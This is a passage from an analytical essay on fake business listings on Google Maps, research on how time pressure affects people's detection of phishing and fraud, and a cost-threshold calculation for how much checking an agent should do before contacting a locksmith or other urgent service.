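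In *Google's advanced verification test in San Diego*, local search specialist Joy Hawkins compared the results for plumbers before and after the deadline. On 9 November she found about eight pages of 20 listings each, but she saved only the first three, so she could confirm at least 60 plumbers with San Diego addresses. After the deadline she found seven, a fall of at least 88 percent (she gave it as more than 89). Counting the other pages would make the fall larger.

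Blumenthal assumed that most of the missing plumbers were fake, and concluded that the new process had uncovered 900 percent more fakes than Google's usual methods. But Hawkins noticed that all seven remaining plumbers had a storefront. Google had removed every firm without one from the ordinary results, whether or not it was honest. Many plumbers work from home and drive to their customers. One reader of Blumenthal's blog wrote that he knew a few great plumbers who did this to keep their costs down.

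Some of the missing firms may have passed advanced verification. In *Google Testing New Local Pack in San Diego with Rollout of Advanced Verification*, Blumenthal described a separate list for firms that had completed the process, each with a check mark beside its name. Hawkins suspected that firms had to pay to appear on it, and Google had told one locksmith that he needed to buy advertising. She noted that only a very small percentage of users were seeing the new results at that point.

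The 53 or more plumbers who vanished were therefore a mixture of fake firms, honest firms without a storefront and honest firms that hadn't finished the paperwork. Neither Hawkins nor Blumenthal reported how many there were of each. Even on assumptions close to Blumenthal's, a large share of the honest plumbers disappeared from the ordinary list. If 48 of the 53 were fake, the other five and the seven survivors make 12 honest plumbers, of whom about 40 percent disappeared. If only half of the 53 were fake, almost 80 percent of the honest plumbers disappeared.

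Blumenthal's reading is also hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which only 0.7 percent of listings for plumbers and similar contractors were abusive. For both to be right, Google would have had to miss nearly all the fake plumbers in San Diego. That is possible, since Google had caught so many fake locksmiths partly by looking for them. But a rule that hid every plumber without a storefront explains much of the fall without any fraud, so the 89 percent figure should not be used as a base rate.

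There was little follow-up. In *Google Expanding Advanced Verification & HSA to Los Angeles*, Blumenthal wrote that the pilot had initially removed just under 90 percent of locksmith listings, whereas Hawkins had counted plumbers. Some of the removed firms had since returned to Maps, but the total was still much lower than before. The firms that returned were presumably genuine, so some of the removals had been false rejections.

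Google simplified the process when it extended the pilot to Los Angeles in early 2017. It approved some firms using information it already had, without asking them to do anything, and shortened the application for the rest. Blumenthal thought the San Diego version had been too expensive. For firms with a public record, the Los Angeles version achieved the same result without a form or a wait. An agent could likewise check existing records first and ask questions only when those records don't settle the matter.

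From June 2017, Google no longer required plumbers to pass the checks before advertising in San Diego and Los Angeles, according to a policy notice from Google (2017). It also introduced checks in the San Francisco Bay Area for advertisers offering locksmith, towing, garage door and auto glass services. The notice covers advertisements, doesn't mention free map listings and gives no reason for the change. But someone designing the checks around the rates in the 2017 study would also have dropped plumbers and kept locksmiths.

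### New listings and altered ones

Eight years later, Google was still removing fake locksmith listings. A Texas business complained that an unlicensed locksmith was impersonating it on Maps, and the resulting investigation led Google to more than 10,000 illegitimate listings. Some were for invented businesses, and others were genuine accounts that had been hacked or hijacked. CBS News reported that many were in "duress verticals", meaning services people seek urgently or under stress.

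On 19 March 2025, Google sued the owner of a Maryland locksmith company in a federal court in California. The docket on PacerMonitor (2025) lists the suit as a breach-of-contract case. Locksmith Ledger's *Is Google Finally Taking Some Action?* (2025) quotes the complaint, in which Google accuses him of inventing businesses and the customers who reviewed them, and of selling information about people who responded to the listings.

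heise online's *Google Maps: Network of fake stores collects user data* reports that people gave away their data simply by sending a request to a fake locksmith. If this is accurate, the network earned money before any locksmith reached a door. An agent that phones five firms to compare prices and gives each one the user's name and address could therefore do some harm even if it never books a fraudulent one. It could avoid most of that harm by giving only the neighbourhood and the type of lock when it asks for a price.

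Halimah DeLaine Prado, Google's general counsel, advised users to pause and check that a company's web address and phone number match the business. That would expose a fake firm using a real company's name. It would not help in another scam she described, in which a customer calls a real company but a "lead generation service" intercepts the call and passes it to the scammers.

Honest locksmiths also have trouble with map listings. Emily Pike, managing editor of Locksmith Ledger, wrote that getting Google to remove scammers and list legitimate locksmiths correctly is just as challenging as fighting the scammers themselves. A missing listing or an outdated address is therefore only weak evidence against a firm.

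Google's totals have grown since the lawsuit. It told CBS News that it had removed or blocked about 12 million fake business profiles in 2023. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) puts the number removed in 2025 at more than 13 million. These totals rise both when scammers try more often and when Google catches more of them. An agent can't turn the 13 million into a base rate without knowing how many of those profiles users saw and which trades they were in. The same difficulty applies to a figure from the Master Locksmiths Association, a British trade body, which told Which? that reports of locksmith scams rose by 136 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with 2025. No newer study has repeated the breakdown by trade and place, so the best rates available are more than ten years old.

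A scammer can also change only the phone number on a genuine listing. Near Media's *Hacking a Business Phone Number on a Google Listing Is (Still) Easy* tested this and found it surprisingly easy. Google has added defences since then. Samantaray reported that Google blocked 79 million inaccurate or unverified edits in 2025, and in April 2026 it began emailing verified owners so that they could review important edits before they appear.

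By September 2026 scammers were using photos instead. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Phone Number in Photo Scam* (2026) describes a roofing company whose listing included an AI-generated image showing the company's name with someone else's phone number. Google displayed it so prominently that it looked like the cover picture. The account that uploaded it had added more than 150 photos to the listings of unrelated businesses across the United States, and the same false number appeared on other firms' images. Naomi Stevens, who manages the roofer's listing, reported the image and received a list of solutions to other problems. She also tried to push it down by adding a logo and more pictures, but this didn't work. *Looking For A Business On Google Maps?* (Williams, 2026) cites a similar complaint from May on Google's help forum, so other accounts may be doing the same.

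The roofer's address, reviews and years in business are real, so an agent that checked only whether the company was genuine would have approved it and might then have called the number in the picture. A person in a hurry could make the same mistake. The listing's phone field still had the right number. An agent that can read both numbers has an advantage if it treats the mismatch as a warning.

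## What time pressure does to people's judgement of fraud

Psychologists explain mistakes such as dialling the number in the roofer's picture by distinguishing two ways of judging a message. Quick (heuristic) processing means relying on one or two familiar cues, such as a logo or a deadline. Careful (systematic) processing means comparing the details with one another and with what one already knows. This takes time and attention, so people short of either tend to judge quickly.

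According to this theory, people stop examining a message once they feel confident enough about it, and a familiar logo may give them that confidence before they check the sender's address. Shang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation*, reviewed 17 studies and found that they consistently linked quick processing with falling for online fraud. But only three of the 17 tested the link directly, and the reviewers warn that people may behave differently in simulations than in real life.

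*Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024) reports an experiment that tracked people's eyes as they read emails. Some were phishing emails, in which a scammer poses as a trustworthy sender to get passwords or money. In 94 cases, participants fell for a phishing email because they trusted the sender, but they had spent more than two seconds reading the sender's details in only 10 of those cases. The researchers later asked 102 participants to mark the suspicious features in four phishing emails each. Participants found at least one in 383 of the 408 cases, so most knew what to look for.

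Conway, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Forest or trees?*, found less support for the idea that haste harms judgement by making people skip cues. They blurred each part of an email, such as the logo or the sender's address, so that their 87 participants had to click on a part to read it. Participants who checked the sender's address were no better at catching phishing emails, and no other pattern of clicks or viewing times was linked to success. The researchers suspect that people judge an email as a whole. If so, haste may harm judgement in some other way.

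### Two ways to get worse

Suppose a man sorts 200 messages, half of them false. With plenty of time, he catches 80 of the 100 false ones and mistakenly rejects 20 of the 100 genuine ones. In a hurry, he might become more trusting and accept more messages of both kinds, or he might get worse at telling them apart.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse judgements like these, measures the two changes separately. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is how well someone distinguishes false from genuine. The criterion, c, is how readily he says "false". Both depend on H, the share of false messages he catches, and F, the share of genuine ones he rejects:

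d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 80 percent becomes 0.84 and 20 percent becomes −0.84. A d' of 0 means he is guessing. A c of 0 means he leans neither way, and a positive c means he leans towards trust.

| | False messages caught (of 100) | Genuine messages rejected (of 100) | d' | c |
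| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unhurried | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Hurried, more trusting | 66 | 10 | 1.69 | 0.43 |
| Hurried, less able to tell | 70 | 30 | 1.05 | 0 |

The more trusting man catches the fewest false messages, although he can tell them from genuine ones as well as before. Urging him to be suspicious would make him judge more like the man in the first row. The same advice would do little for the man in the last row, who needs more time or better evidence, because he would catch more false messages only by rejecting even more genuine ones. Researchers can't distinguish these two problems with an experiment that counts only the frauds people miss, because it doesn't measure F.

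### Five minutes for 36 emails

In *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) asked 224 university students and staff, with an average age of 19, to rate 36 emails on a six-point scale from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate". Half of the emails were phishing and half were genuine. One randomly chosen group had five minutes for the whole task, or about eight seconds per email. The other group worked at its own pace and took 10 to 15 minutes.

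The hurried group had an average d' of 1.00, compared with 1.19 for the unhurried group. The researchers also calculated the area under the curve, which is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen phishing email as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would give 0.5. The hurried group scored 0.73 and the unhurried group 0.76.

Both differences were statistically significant but small. Time pressure accounted for about 3 percent of the variation between participants in d' and 4 percent in the area under the curve. For someone with no bias toward calling emails fraudulent or genuine, a d' of 1.19 means judging about 72 percent of emails correctly, and 1.00 means about 69 percent. Over 36 emails, that person would make roughly eleven mistakes under time pressure instead of ten. Jones and colleagues called the influence modest and noted that a tighter time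 limit might have had a different effect.

Some participants also attempted three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. People who avoided the wrong answers were better at judging emails, which fits the idea that quick processing causes mistakes. Puzzle scores explained about 9 percent of the variation in d', more than the time limit did.

Appearance misled people about both fake and genuine emails. The phishing emails that fooled the most participants imitated FedEx, Amazon and PayPal, with the right logos and formatting. Two genuine emails, from a flat-sharing site and a student discount scheme, looked so unprofessional that most people took them for phishing. These averages combine both groups, so they don't show the effect of time pressure. But a person who judges by appearance will also distrust an honest locksmith with a clumsy website.

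Jones and colleagues did not report each group's criterion, so it is unclear whether the hurried participants also became more trusting. Sturman, Valenzuela and colleagues (2023) measured both sensitivity and criterion in two experiments with 191 people each, reported in *The role of cue utilization in the detection of phishing emails*. Sensitivity was again higher when participants had more time. Participants' criterion depended on how many phishing-like features an email had.

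Being busy may have a different effect from being short of time. Conway and colleagues asked half of their participants to remember a pattern of coloured squares while judging each email. Compared with the other participants, they caught about 7 percentage points fewer of the phishing emails but correctly accepted about 9 points more of the genuine ones. This is roughly what one would expect if the memory task made them more trusting without changing their ability to tell phishing from genuine emails. A traveller searching for a phone number while watching the departures board and calming a child is both busy and short of time.

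### Threats and prizes

In an emergency, people are trying to avoid a loss. Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025) tested whether this affects how people judge fraud in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*. They wrote 16 short scenarios based on real cases, eight fraudulent and eight genuine. In each group, four scenarios concerned a possible gain and four a possible loss. In their example of a fraud that threatens a loss, a caller poses as the police and tells the victim to move his money to a "safe account" to prove his innocence.

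The 170 participants, recruited through the Chinese messaging app WeChat, each judged all 16 scenarios. Half of them had a time limit for each question. The researchers used a 2 × 2 design to compare time pressure with no time pressure, and threats of loss with promises of gain.

| | Average d' | Share of variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time limit | 1.70 | 4.5% |
| No time limit | 2.49 | |
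| Frauds that threaten a loss | 0.88 | 4.4% |
| Frauds that promise a gain | 1.22 | |

Each of the first two scores appears to be the sum of a person's results for both kinds of fraud, so they are not comparable with Jones and colleagues' scores. Halved, they are about 0.85 and 1.25.

Time pressure made people significantly worse at recognizing frauds that threatened a loss, but had no significant effect on recognizing frauds that promised a gain. This interaction between time pressure and type of fraud explained 2.9 percent of the variation. Lyu and colleagues suggest that an unexpected prize is such a strong sign of fraud that people notice it even in a hurry, whereas frauds that use threats lack such a clear sign and take longer to recognize.

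This explanation applies well to fake help. A fake support line offers the caller what she was looking for, at an ordinary price or with a small refund, so she has no unbelievable promise to notice. If haste does most harm where the signs of fraud are faint, it should do more harm with fake help than with lottery scams.

However, the experiment doesn't establish that. There were only four scenarios of each kind, so one changed answer moves a person's score on the fraudulent ones by 25 percentage points, and the difference between threats and prizes could come from the particular stories the researchers chose. They give the four group averages only in a chart. The time limits were also generous, because the researchers set them by rounding up the unhurried group's average time. On one question, the average was 36 seconds and the limit was 40. The group with time limits did report feeling more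 pressure, so some of the harm may have come from watching the clock and worrying about losing their fee.

The participants had nothing to lose in the scenarios themselves. They read about a threat that someone else had made, which is imposed urgency, and decided whether to believe it. A woman who is locked out already knows her problem is real and has to decide whom to call, which neither kind of scenario tested.

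### Urgent words and busy people

Many phishing emails demand a reply within a day or two. In *Unrealistic Promises and Urgent Wording Differently Affect Suspicion of Phishing* (2021), Tornblad, Armstrong and colleagues gave 353 students 24 emails, half of which set a deadline of 48 hours or less. The students had no time limit, so the study tested the effect of urgent wording without actual time pressure.

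The deadline did not significantly change how often students suspected the phishing emails, but it made them more suspicious of the genuine ones. Promises of money aroused more suspicion than threats of losing it, which agrees with Lyu and colleagues. The lack of a significant effect on the phishing emails is hard to interpret because the students could barely tell them from genuine ones. They judged 37 or 38 percent of the phishing emails to be phishing, and 33 or 34 percent of the genuine ones, which gives a d' of about 0.1.

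Other features that genuine emails share with phishing can also lead people to misjudge them. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) reports that the odds of people judging a genuine email correctly fell by about 32 percent with each additional phishing-related signal it contained.

A bank that texts a customer about a suspicious payment has good reason to ask for a quick answer. A customer who has learned that urgent messages are scams may ignore the text while the thief keeps spending. An agent that treats urgent wording as strong evidence of fraud would make the same mistake by rejecting genuine requests.

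In most of these experiments, participants knew they were judging whether messages were genuine, whereas people reading their email are normally thinking about other things. Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility*, asked 26 people to play an office worker organizing an event, and hid four phishing emails among the 45 in the inbox. Participants completed two 15-minute sessions, one with twice as much work as the other. In the busier session they spent half as long reading each email but did not click on more phishing links or attachments overall.

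With 26 people and two phishing emails per session, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. In a later analysis, the researchers noticed that busy participants were more likely to click on phishing emails that seemed relevant to their task than on the others, a difference that disappeared when they had less to do. This is only a hint, but *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) also found that relevance matters. The 180 American workers in that study found AI-written phishing emails more believable when the details matched their own roles and routines. The same may apply to a traveller who searches for an airline's number, since every result she sees is relevant to her task.

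### Strong emotion

People in emergencies are often frightened or angry as well as rushed. In *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017) had 231 people play a computer game for money. The researchers rigged the game to excite some players with a run of small wins, frustrate others with a run of losses and leave the rest calm. After each round, the players saw an advertisement that US regulators had classed as misleading, such as one for a car product that supposedly saved fuel.

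Excited and frustrated players said they were more likely to buy the products than calm players did, but they didn't find the advertisements any more believable. Age made no significant difference to these effects, although the researchers had expected older people to be more affected.

The main analysis covers only the roughly six in ten players who responded to the game as intended. Leaving out the others undoes part of the benefit of random assignment, because people who are easily stirred up may differ in other ways too. When the researchers included everyone, the effect was weaker. They also had no actual purchases to study and didn't ask which emotions the players felt. The emotion matters because earlier work the researchers cite found that anger makes people more optimistic about risks and fear makes them less so, and a woman alone on a dark street may be more afraid than angry.

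If the result holds in emergencies, though, it suggests that checks can't prevent every bad payment, because people may pay someone they don't believe just to end the problem. Richard, the grandfather in Bolton, paid £456 to get a cold toddler indoors. Telling him the price was suspicious would probably have helped less than finding him another locksmith who could come quickly.

### From the laboratory to the doorstep

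The effects of time pressure in these experiments are small compared with the differences between messages. Raywood Burke's *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility* found that between 13.3 and 87.5 percent of people were willing to respond, depending on the email's context. In *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, Sommestad and Karlzén combined 48 papers on test emails sent to people outside the laboratory. On average, 21 percent fell for them.

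*Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* describes a test in which researchers sent health-care staff a phishing email that exploited an ongoing geopolitical crisis. More than half clicked. The crisis may not explain the high click rate, because the researchers had no calm version of the email for comparison, and they note that health-care organizations are especially vulnerable to such attacks.

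Most of the other evidence comes from students and online volunteers who judged emails and didn't need help with anything. A real emergency could impair people's judgement far more than a five-minute limit. It could also make some people more careful, since they have more at stake than a prize draw. The task also differs, because participants judged messages sent to them, whereas a person who needs a plumber looks for one and expects strangers to answer.

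### What follows for an agent

The research supports letting an agent do the checking, provided it checks the same way whether or not its user is in a hurry. It gives no reason to think that the agent judges worse when the user is cold and anxious. Only tests on agents can show whether a deadline in the instructions makes them skip steps.

Giving people more time would achieve little by itself. Unhurried participants in the experiment by Jones and colleagues still misjudged more than a quarter of the emails, because they had only the emails to judge by. An agent may be able to find the company's own website and compare the numbers in the eight seconds that a hurried participant had for each email. This outside evidence is the main advantage of delegating the check, and it would help a calm user too.

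That advantage disappears if the agent finds a phone number, checks nothing and asks a hurried user to confirm it. The agent should finish its own check before it asks, then tell the user what it found, for example that the licensing register lists the firm under the same number.

The user's haste is a weaker argument for a stricter evidence threshold, because it only makes her less likely to catch a fake that the agent has missed. It does not make a locksmith's listing more likely to be fake. Based on the figures from Jones and colleagues, if 100 fraudulent contacts got past an agent, an unhurried user would miss about 28 and a hurried one about 31. The increase could be larger if hurry also made her more trusting. In the invented example of the man sorting messages, the number missed rose from 20 to 34.

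## How much evidence to require: a calculation

If the user's haste is a poor guide to how much evidence to require, the agent would do better to compare what she would lose to a fraudulent contact with what she would lose by looking for another. Doctors face a similar choice when a patient may have a disease. They can treat at once, test first or withhold treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives the probabilities of disease at which the best choice changes, and the same method works for phone numbers.

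The dollar amounts and the accuracy of the checks below are illustrative. The fraud rates are the shares of fake locksmiths in Google's search results in 2014–15, which were 15.6 percent for New York City and 83.3 percent for West Harrison.

### The threshold for using a contact

Let p be the probability that a contact is fraudulent, L the user's loss if the agent uses a fraudulent contact, and D the user's loss if the agent drops the contact and finds help elsewhere, including the loss from the extra wait.

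If the agent calls a false locksmith, the user loses L and still needs a locksmith, so she pays D as well. Using the contact therefore costs p(L + D) on average, while dropping it always costs D. The agent should use it only if

p < D / (L + D)

The right-hand side is the evidence threshold. Suppose a false locksmith would cost the woman on the doorstep $300, and starting again would cost her $20. The threshold is then 20/320, or 6.25 percent. On a freezing night, starting again might cost her $100, and the threshold would rise to 100/400, or 25 percent. The threshold is looser when her need is more pressing because giving up a locksmith who may be genuine costs her more.

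In the medical version, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018, *The threshold model revisited*). Replacing B with D and H with L gives the minimum certainty the agent needs that a locksmith is genuine, which is 93.75 percent in the first case and 75 percent in the second. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* likewise takes urgent need into account. Its threshold depends on the patient's condition, because withholding treatment does more harm to a severely ill patient.

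### When a check pays

A check takes t minutes, and the user loses c for each minute of waiting. The check catches a share s of fraudulent contacts and wrongly rejects a share f of genuine ones.

If the agent would otherwise call the number unchecked, the check saves L each time it catches a fraud. It costs c·t in waiting, plus D each time it rejects a genuine locksmith. It pays if

p·s·L > c·t + (1 − p)·f·D

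In the freezing night example, D = $100 and c = $10 a minute, and the check has s = 0.8 and f = 0.05. At New York's rate of 15.6 percent, the check prevents $37.44 of fraud on average and causes $4.22 in losses from false rejections. The difference is $33.22, so the check is worth running if it takes less than about 3.3 minutes.

For the milder night, with D = $20 and c = $2, the same formula gives about 18 minutes. That is far too long, because 18 minutes of waiting costs $36 and she could drop the listing for $20. The formula goes wrong because it compares the check with calling unchecked, which the agent would not do here: 15.6 percent is above the threshold of 6.25 percent. The check has to beat dropping the listing. Its benefit is that it may clear a genuine locksmith and save D, and its danger is that it may clear a fraudulent one. It pays if

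(1 − p)(1 − f)·D − p(1 − s)·L > c·t

The left-hand side is $16.04 minus $9.36, or $6.68, so the limit is again about 3.3 minutes. The two limits match only because of the numbers chosen.

In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, Böttcher and Felder (2025) derive both formulas for medical tests. They trace the first one to Charles Peirce, who used it in 1884 to value tornado forecasts. Peirce left out the case in which tornadoes are so likely that people would take precautions without a forecast. An agent that used only the first formula would leave out the same case and keep users waiting while it investigated listings it should have abandoned.

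Even a perfect check is worth only a limited amount. According to QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem*, a lecture on when to stop gathering evidence, no observation is worth buying if it costs more than the product of the two possible losses divided by their sum. Here that limit, L·D/(L + D), is $18.75 on the milder night and $75 on the freezing one, or about nine minutes and seven and a half minutes of waiting, respectively.

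### How urgency changes what to check

Each formula also gives a limit on p for a check of known length. For a two-minute check with the same accuracy, the limits are:

| | Call without checking | Check first | Drop without checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milder night (D = $20, c = $2) | p below 2.1% | 2.1% to 19% | p above 19% |
| Freezing night (D = $100, c = $10) | p below 10.2% | 10.2% to 48% | p above 48% |

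Urgency raises both limits. If a listing has a 5 percent chance of being fraudulent, the agent should check it on the milder night but call straight away on the freezing one. If the chance is 30 percent, the agent should drop the listing on the milder night but check it on the freezing one. So when the need is urgent, the agent should do less checking of fairly safe contacts and more checking of doubtful ones it would otherwise drop.

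The New York locksmith falls in the middle column on both nights. On the freezing night, his 15.6 percent is below the 25 percent threshold, so calling him without a check is better than dropping him, but a quick check is better still. A plumber at the 0.4 percent in Google's records would need no check on either night.

*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* used the same approach in Burkina Faso. The researchers calculated the range of malaria probabilities in which a rapid test was worth doing, then compared that range with the rate of malaria in each age group and season. An agent could make the same comparison for each trade and place.

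Urgency also affects which check to choose, because rejecting a genuine business does more harm when the need is pressing. Suppose an agent rejected every locksmith with an internet phone number. In Google's records, that would exclude 90.6 percent of the suspended listings and 33.7 percent of the active ones. On the milder night this check would be worth $6.79, slightly more than the illustrative check's $6.68. On the freezing night it would be worth only $13.96, compared with $33.22 for the illustrative check, because it would turn away a third of the honest locksmiths when the user most needs one.

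### Several checks in a row

In West Harrison, a listing that passes one check is still about as likely to be fraudulent as genuine. The odds of fraud are the probability of fraud divided by the probability that the contact is genuine, so a fraud probability of 83.3 percent gives odds of about 5 to 1. A fraudulent listing passes the illustrative check 20 percent of the time and a genuine one 95 percent of the time, so each pass divides the odds by 95/20, or 4.75.

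| Checks passed | Probability of fraud, New York City | Probability of fraud, West Harrison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15.6% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 51% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 4.4% |

In West Harrison, the agent needs two passed checks to get the probability of fraud below 25 percent and three to get it below 6.25 percent. Someone who wants a plumber next month, with a threshold of 6.25 percent and a fraud rate of 0.4 percent, has an agent that needs no checks. The freezing user in West Harrison has a threshold four times as loose, at 25 percent, yet her agent has to run two checks. Her need raised D, which loosened the threshold, but the trade and the place raised p, which increased the amount of checking.

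These figures assume that the checks are independent. If the third check only reads a copy of the second check's source, the probability stays at 18 percent, no matter how many copies agree. Böttcher and Felder make the same assumption about medical tests and acknowledge that real results may be correlated.

An agent can decide how many checks to run as it goes, using a method from *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945). After each observation, the observer accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or continues if the evidence lies between two cutoffs. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average. When QuantEcon simulated the method and doubled the penalty for each observation, the simulated decision-maker took fewer observations and was right less often. An agent should therefore run fewer checks on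 a given contact when each minute of delay does the user more harm, and that user will sometimes be defrauded by a contact that the agent would have caught for a user who could wait.

The order of the checks also matters. Böttcher and Felder show that order affects the time and other resources a set of tests is expected to take, but not what the tests reveal. If a contact must pass every check, the agent should start with a quick one that a fake is likely to fail. For example, a two-second comparison that exposes most fakes should come before a phone call.

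The thresholds give the number of passes an agent needs. Whether it should start checking depends partly on how long each check takes, because most listings in West Harrison will fail and the time spent on them is lost. At D = $20, a run of three checks is worthwhile only if each takes less than about 17 seconds. At D = $100, a run of two is worthwhile only if each takes less than about 23 seconds. Adding another check raises both limits, but they stay under a minute. An agent with slower checks should look for a locksmith outside the local map results.

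That advice assumes the agent has somewhere better to look. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the classic threshold model requires losses that don't depend on the probability, but here they can. If the next locksmith has to come from the same list, D includes the risk that he is fraudulent too, so the agent gains nothing by swapping one unchecked listing for another.

In New York, $20 is a reasonable value for D if the agent will run a two-minute check on the next listing. About $2.70 covers finding that listing, $4 covers checking it, $9.40 covers the risk that a fraud passes the check, and the remaining $4 covers the chance of having to start yet again. In West Harrison, the agent would go through about seven listings for each genuine one that passed three checks, so D would be well above $20 unless a firm from another town could come.

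### Emergency numbers and stolen cards

For a public emergency number, p is close to zero and D is enormous. Suppose p is one in 10,000 and L and D are both $100,000. A check that catches 80 percent of false numbers would prevent an average loss of $8. If it also wrongly rejected the real number 5 percent of the time, it would cost about $5,000 on average, not counting the time it took, so the agent should dial at once. The calculation is different for a poison helpline that the agent has to search for, because p is then the risk that the search result is false.

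A stolen bank card makes L large because a fake support line could empty the customer's savings, and D large because the thief is still spending. Suppose L is $5,000, D is $200 and each minute costs $20. The threshold is 200/5,200, or 3.8 percent, which is stricter than for the lockout on the milder night, although each minute costs ten times as much. The threshold depends on the ratio of D to L, so a bigger emergency doesn't loosen it if the possible loss from fraud grows in proportion. If L, D and c all rose tenfold, neither the threshold nor the time worth spending on a check would change.

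If the agent found the fraud line by searching and gives it a 2 percent chance of being false, calling is better than dropping it. Checking the number first is better still if it takes less than about three and a half minutes. But if the customer has the bank's app on her phone, with a number in it, dropping the searched number delays her by perhaps half a minute, which is worth $10. The threshold for calling the searched number then falls to a 0.2 percent chance of its being false. Since 2 percent is above that, the agent should use the number in the app. An agent should therefore look for a trusted alternative before it spends time investigating a doubtful contact.

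### When the inputs are guesses

Nobody has measured p for most kinds of help, but a rough estimate is often enough. Expected losses rise linearly with p, so for a single contact, an agent that thinks p is equally likely to be 5 or 26.2 percent should act as if it were the average, 15.6 percent. On the milder night, any estimate between 2.1 and 19 percent leads to the same two-minute check, and a small error changes the decision only near those limits. The New York figure may be close to the upper limit, since it counts only the fakes that Google caught. If the true rate was twice as high, the agent should have dropped the listing on the milder night.

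The calculation also shows which wrong guess is worse. Suppose the agent can't tell whether p is 1 percent or 15.6 percent.

| | Cost of a needless check (p is really 1%) | Cost of a missed check (p is really 15.6%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Milder night | $2.59 | $32.60 |
| Freezing night | $22.55 | $13.22 |

An agent in doubt should check on the milder night, but on the freezing night a needless check does more harm than skipping a needed one. "When in doubt, check" is therefore a poor rule for the most urgent requests unless the checks are very fast.

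Language models don't necessarily make such trade-offs unprompted. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a puzzle with three boxes, one of which held a prize. The model could pick a box at once or look inside one first, but each look shrank the prize. When the prompt stated the probability for each box, the model followed the best possible strategy in 94 percent of the puzzles. Without the probabilities, it did so in 23 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody could reliably find the best strategy without the probabilities, but it shows the model could do the reasoning once it had them.

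In a more realistic coding task without stated probabilities, the model always ran a test before it tried the full program, however large the penalty for testing, and training did not stop this. The model's stated confidence in its answers to factual questions was also off by about 62 percentage points on average, and by 3 points after the researchers corrected it against past results. Supplying probabilities improved scores on the realistic tasks only slightly, for instance from 0.283 to 0.293 on the factual questions. Larger models may need less help. Still, a designer would do better to give an agent a table of fraud rates by trade and place than to let it rely on its own estimates.

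D is easier to learn because the agent can ask the user. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that agents ask a question only if the expected improvement to the final action outweighs the burden of interrupting the user. By that test, it is usually worth asking whether anyone is in danger, since the answer can change D a thousandfold, but usually not which brand of lock she has.

A harder problem is that money doesn't measure everything at stake. A false locksmith is a stranger at the door at midnight who knows that the user is alone, and some people would pay a lot to avoid that. Djulbegovic and colleagues handle such preferences by multiplying the harm by a weight. If the user considers being defrauded three times as bad as losing $300, the threshold on the milder night falls from 6.25 to 2.2 percent. If she instead considers the wait three times as bad as its dollar value, the threshold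 rises to about 17 percent. Both preferences are reasonable, and there is no way to choose between them by arithmetic.

Doctors have had decades to solve this problem and haven't. Djulbegovic and colleagues write that doctors seldom use the threshold model because its thresholds seem implausibly far from those they apply in practice. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, researchers have tried several times to quantify the treatment threshold and still don't agree on the best method. An agent's designer should expect the same difficulty, and use the calculation to find which facts would change a decision rather than to produce a precise percentage.

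### Scammers who learn the rule

Unlike diseases, scammers can read an agent's published policy and adapt to it. If the policy were to check locksmiths and trust plumbers, some fake locksmiths would register as plumbers. Something similar has happened on Google Maps. Huang and colleagues found that 10 percent of abusive US listings had switched to an unrelated category after Google verified them, and three-quarters of those became locksmiths. They suggest that the scammers first registered in low-risk categories because they expected less scrutiny there.

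Scammers can also learn to pass a particular check. In the same records, 80.4 percent of abusive locksmiths verified by mail later moved to a different postcode, compared with 9.7 percent of active ones. Such a move distinguished fakes nearly as well as the illustrative check. Google then tightened its rules on moving a listing, so checking for moves would probably catch fewer fakes.

Suppose scammers adapt until the illustrative check catches 40 percent of them instead of 80. A pass then lowers the chance that a New York listing is a scam from 15.6 percent to only 10.5 percent. On the milder night, that is still above the threshold, so the agent would drop the listing whether it passed or failed. The check's value falls suddenly to zero because a check has value only if its result can change what the agent does. On the freezing night, the check is worth about a minute and a half.

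Designers can respond by measuring s and p again from time to time. An agent could also check a small random share of the contacts it would normally trust, to detect a rise in false plumbers before it harms many users. The users whose contacts are checked would wait a little longer for the benefit of others.

### The case for a fixed rule

With so many guessed inputs, a short fixed rule might do better than a calculation. The best evidence for this comes from *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, in which Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) studied 165,000 cases where American judges had decided whether to release a defendant before trial or set bail. Their rule scored defendants on only two facts, their age and how many court dates they had missed, yet it performed almost exactly as well as a machine-learning model that used 64. They estimated that judges who followed the rule could release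 84 percent of defendants instead of 69 percent, while missed court dates would rise only from 13.3 to 13.6 percent. In 22 other fields, similar checklists often rivalled complex models.

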